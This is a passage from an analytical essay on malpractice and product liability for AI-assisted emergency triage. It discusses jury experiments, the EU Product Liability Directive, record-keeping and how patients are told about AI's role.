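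In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants hospitals and software vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they required the product's use. A hospital that makes every triage nurse use a classifier fits this description, but the proposed protection is for physicians, not nurses.

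### How jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

Few malpractice cases reach a jury, but expectations about juries influence settlements. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. The share was half when AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when AI had found it.

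Information about the AI's accuracy made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A published validation record could therefore protect nurses in court as well as help them at work.

A follow-up by the same research group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, used the brain bleed case again with 282 participants. The AI always flagged the scan correctly. 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The difference is about 22 percentage points, plus or minus 11. A hospital that records the nurse's own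 judgement before showing the recommendation would create similar evidence, though a triage level entered after a few minutes may impress jurors less than a second reading of a scan.

In an earlier experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) described a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected the dose an AI recommended. They varied whether that dose was standard care. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added two German groups. In German malpractice cases, court-appointed medical experts have much of the influence that juries have in the US.

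| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts advice to give nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

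(The 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Every group judged doctors least reasonable when they rejected AI advice that agreed with standard care. Among US adults, the rating penalty for doing so fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, though a different company recruited the participants. When the AI recommended something unusual, following or rejecting the advice made little difference to the doctor's rating. The 71-year-old's case resembles this, because the ESI suggests considering a higher priority and the classifier recommends the lower one. If these results apply to triage nurses, jurors would judge the nurse about the same for choosing either priority.

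These experiments suggest that nurses have a legal reason to follow a high score. A nurse who lowers the priority of a patient whom the classifier flagged is in the same position as the radiologist who dismissed a correct alert. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from doing so, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. In triage, the same reluctance would lead to more over-triage. Raising the priority of a patient with a low score carries less legal risk, because the people who then wait longer will rarely know why.

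Clinicians may feel that neither following nor rejecting a recommendation is safe. Marks & Clerk quotes Medical Protection, a British organization that defends clinicians against claims, as warning that clinicians could face allegations of negligence if they reject good advice and absorb the liability for the system's mistake if they follow bad advice. The experiments can't show how large either risk is for a triage nurse, because participants read short descriptions of doctors' decisions, heard no expert witnesses and, unlike a real jury, did not discuss the case.

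### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, whereas American law is unsettled on the point. It covers products placed on the market or first used after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Each member state has to write the rules into national law, and by August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

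Patients must prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. The explanatory notes in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, pre-publication text) give the example of a smoke alarm. A triage classifier has a similar purpose, but nobody can expect it to catch every critically ill patient, so a court would probably compare its record with what the company had promised.

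Several of the directive's provisions make it harder for a company to pass the blame to the nurse. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes made through lack of concentration, so a company that tells nurses to check every recommendation must still allow for nurses who are too busy to do it. The company's liability to the patient stays the same even if the nurse's mistake contributed to the harm. A contract cannot limit that liability either, so a clause like the one in *Sampson* would not defeat the patient's claim.

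The language-model supplier may be liable as the maker of a defective component. It has a defence if the fault came from the design of the whole product or from the classifier company's instructions, which could include the prompt. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a classifier for its own use, and it can become one if it substantially modifies a purchased system.

The explanatory notes exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and a company might argue that a generated explanation is only information. That argument looks weak when the software produces the text to help a nurse act on its recommendation, but the rules are too new for courts to have settled the question.

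The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose records in an understandable form, and must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

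National law still governs claims that a nurse or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act sufficient.

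### Whether the division of labour makes errors traceable

Separating the classifier from the language model makes software errors easier to trace. An investigator can reproduce the score by running the saved inputs through the saved classifier, then compare the language model's text with the attributions. In the case of the invented asthma attack, this would quickly show that the score was sound and that the diagnosis came from the language model. If a language model did both jobs, there would be no attributions to check its text against.

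All this depends on the hospital saving the right records.

| What to save | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| All inputs, with times and blanks, and the original note if a language model extracted data from it | Whether the classifier had the right information |
| Score, threshold and recommended priority | What the classifier recommended |
| Versions of the classifier, attribution software, language model and prompt template | Whether the error followed an update |
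| All attributions and the base value | Whether the text matched the numbers |
| The full prompt | Whether the language model received a fact that it left out |
| The exact text on the screen and the result of any automatic check | What the nurse could have read |
| The nurse's first judgement, final decision and reason for any override, with times | What the nurse decided, and whether the recommendation came first |

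The hospital must save the explanation as it was displayed, because a language model may word it differently the next time. If the hospital saves the nurse's override but not the explanation, the nurse's decision will be the best-documented part of the case, and the nurse may be unfairly blamed for the system's failure.

The EU AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for six months, which is too short for liability claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, patients have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is liable, and their right to compensation normally ends after ten years. Keeping the logs for ten years would be safer for everyone. The directive's explanatory notes also say that courts should presume a product defective if it lacks logging that the law requires.

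Even complete records can't show how the explanation affected the nurse. In the invented figures used earlier, nurses follow wrong advice 50% of the time with a score alone and 70% of the time with a score and an explanation. Of 100 nurses who see wrong advice with an explanation, 70 follow it. If the explanation never led a nurse to reject wrong advice they would otherwise have followed, 50 of those 70 would have followed it anyway. The chance that the explanation made the difference for any one harmed patient is therefore 20/70, or about 29%. US courts in civil cases normally ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm. No patient could prove that from these figures alone, although the explanations caused more than a quarter of the errors. An explanation would have to more than double the rate at which nurses follow wrong advice before the figures alone could prove a patient's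 case.

The fifth premise therefore holds for the software, if the hospital keeps good records, but not for the decision as a whole. Even a randomized trial of explanations would measure their effect on nurses as a group, not on one patient's care.

### More suppliers, more people to blame

A further objection is that an ML-first workflow adds a company that can also blame someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* argues that, in general, the more complex a system is, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility when something goes wrong. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. This division works when an error falls within one party's responsibilities, but the case of the missing oxygen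 reading does not, because the hospital's link failed, the classifier treated a blank as reassuring, and the explanation left the blank out. Each party could argue that the harm would not have happened without another's mistake.

The EU directive partly answers the objection. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. US patients may have to do more themselves to establish which company owes what. A hospital can reduce the problem by making one company contractually responsible for the whole system, including the language model. It can also replace the language model with template sentences, which leaves one fewer supplier involved.

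### What patients should be told

A patient in pain at the triage desk can't take in much about software. A short notice could explain that a computer program helps estimate how urgently people need care, that a nurse makes the decision, and that anyone who feels worse should tell staff at once. The nurse could also read out the entries that most affect the score, since the patient is the person most likely to know if one is wrong, such as a mistaken entry for asthma.

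Asking for consent at every visit is harder to justify. EisnerAmper describes a US lawsuit that seeks this for AI that records medical conversations, but a patient can refuse a recording and still see the doctor as usual. Someone who refuses a triage score must still join the same queue as patients the classifier has scored. A hospital could offer to have the nurse decide alone, but it should not treat a notice on the wall as proof that patients accepted the risk of an error.

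When a patient is harmed, the hospital should tell them, without waiting for a complaint, what the classifier recommended, what the nurse saw and decided, what went wrong, and what nobody can determine. If a later check finds that the classifier underestimated the risk for people with asthma, the hospital should search its records for those who waited too long and contact them, because they have no other way to learn that the classifier's score contributed to the delay.
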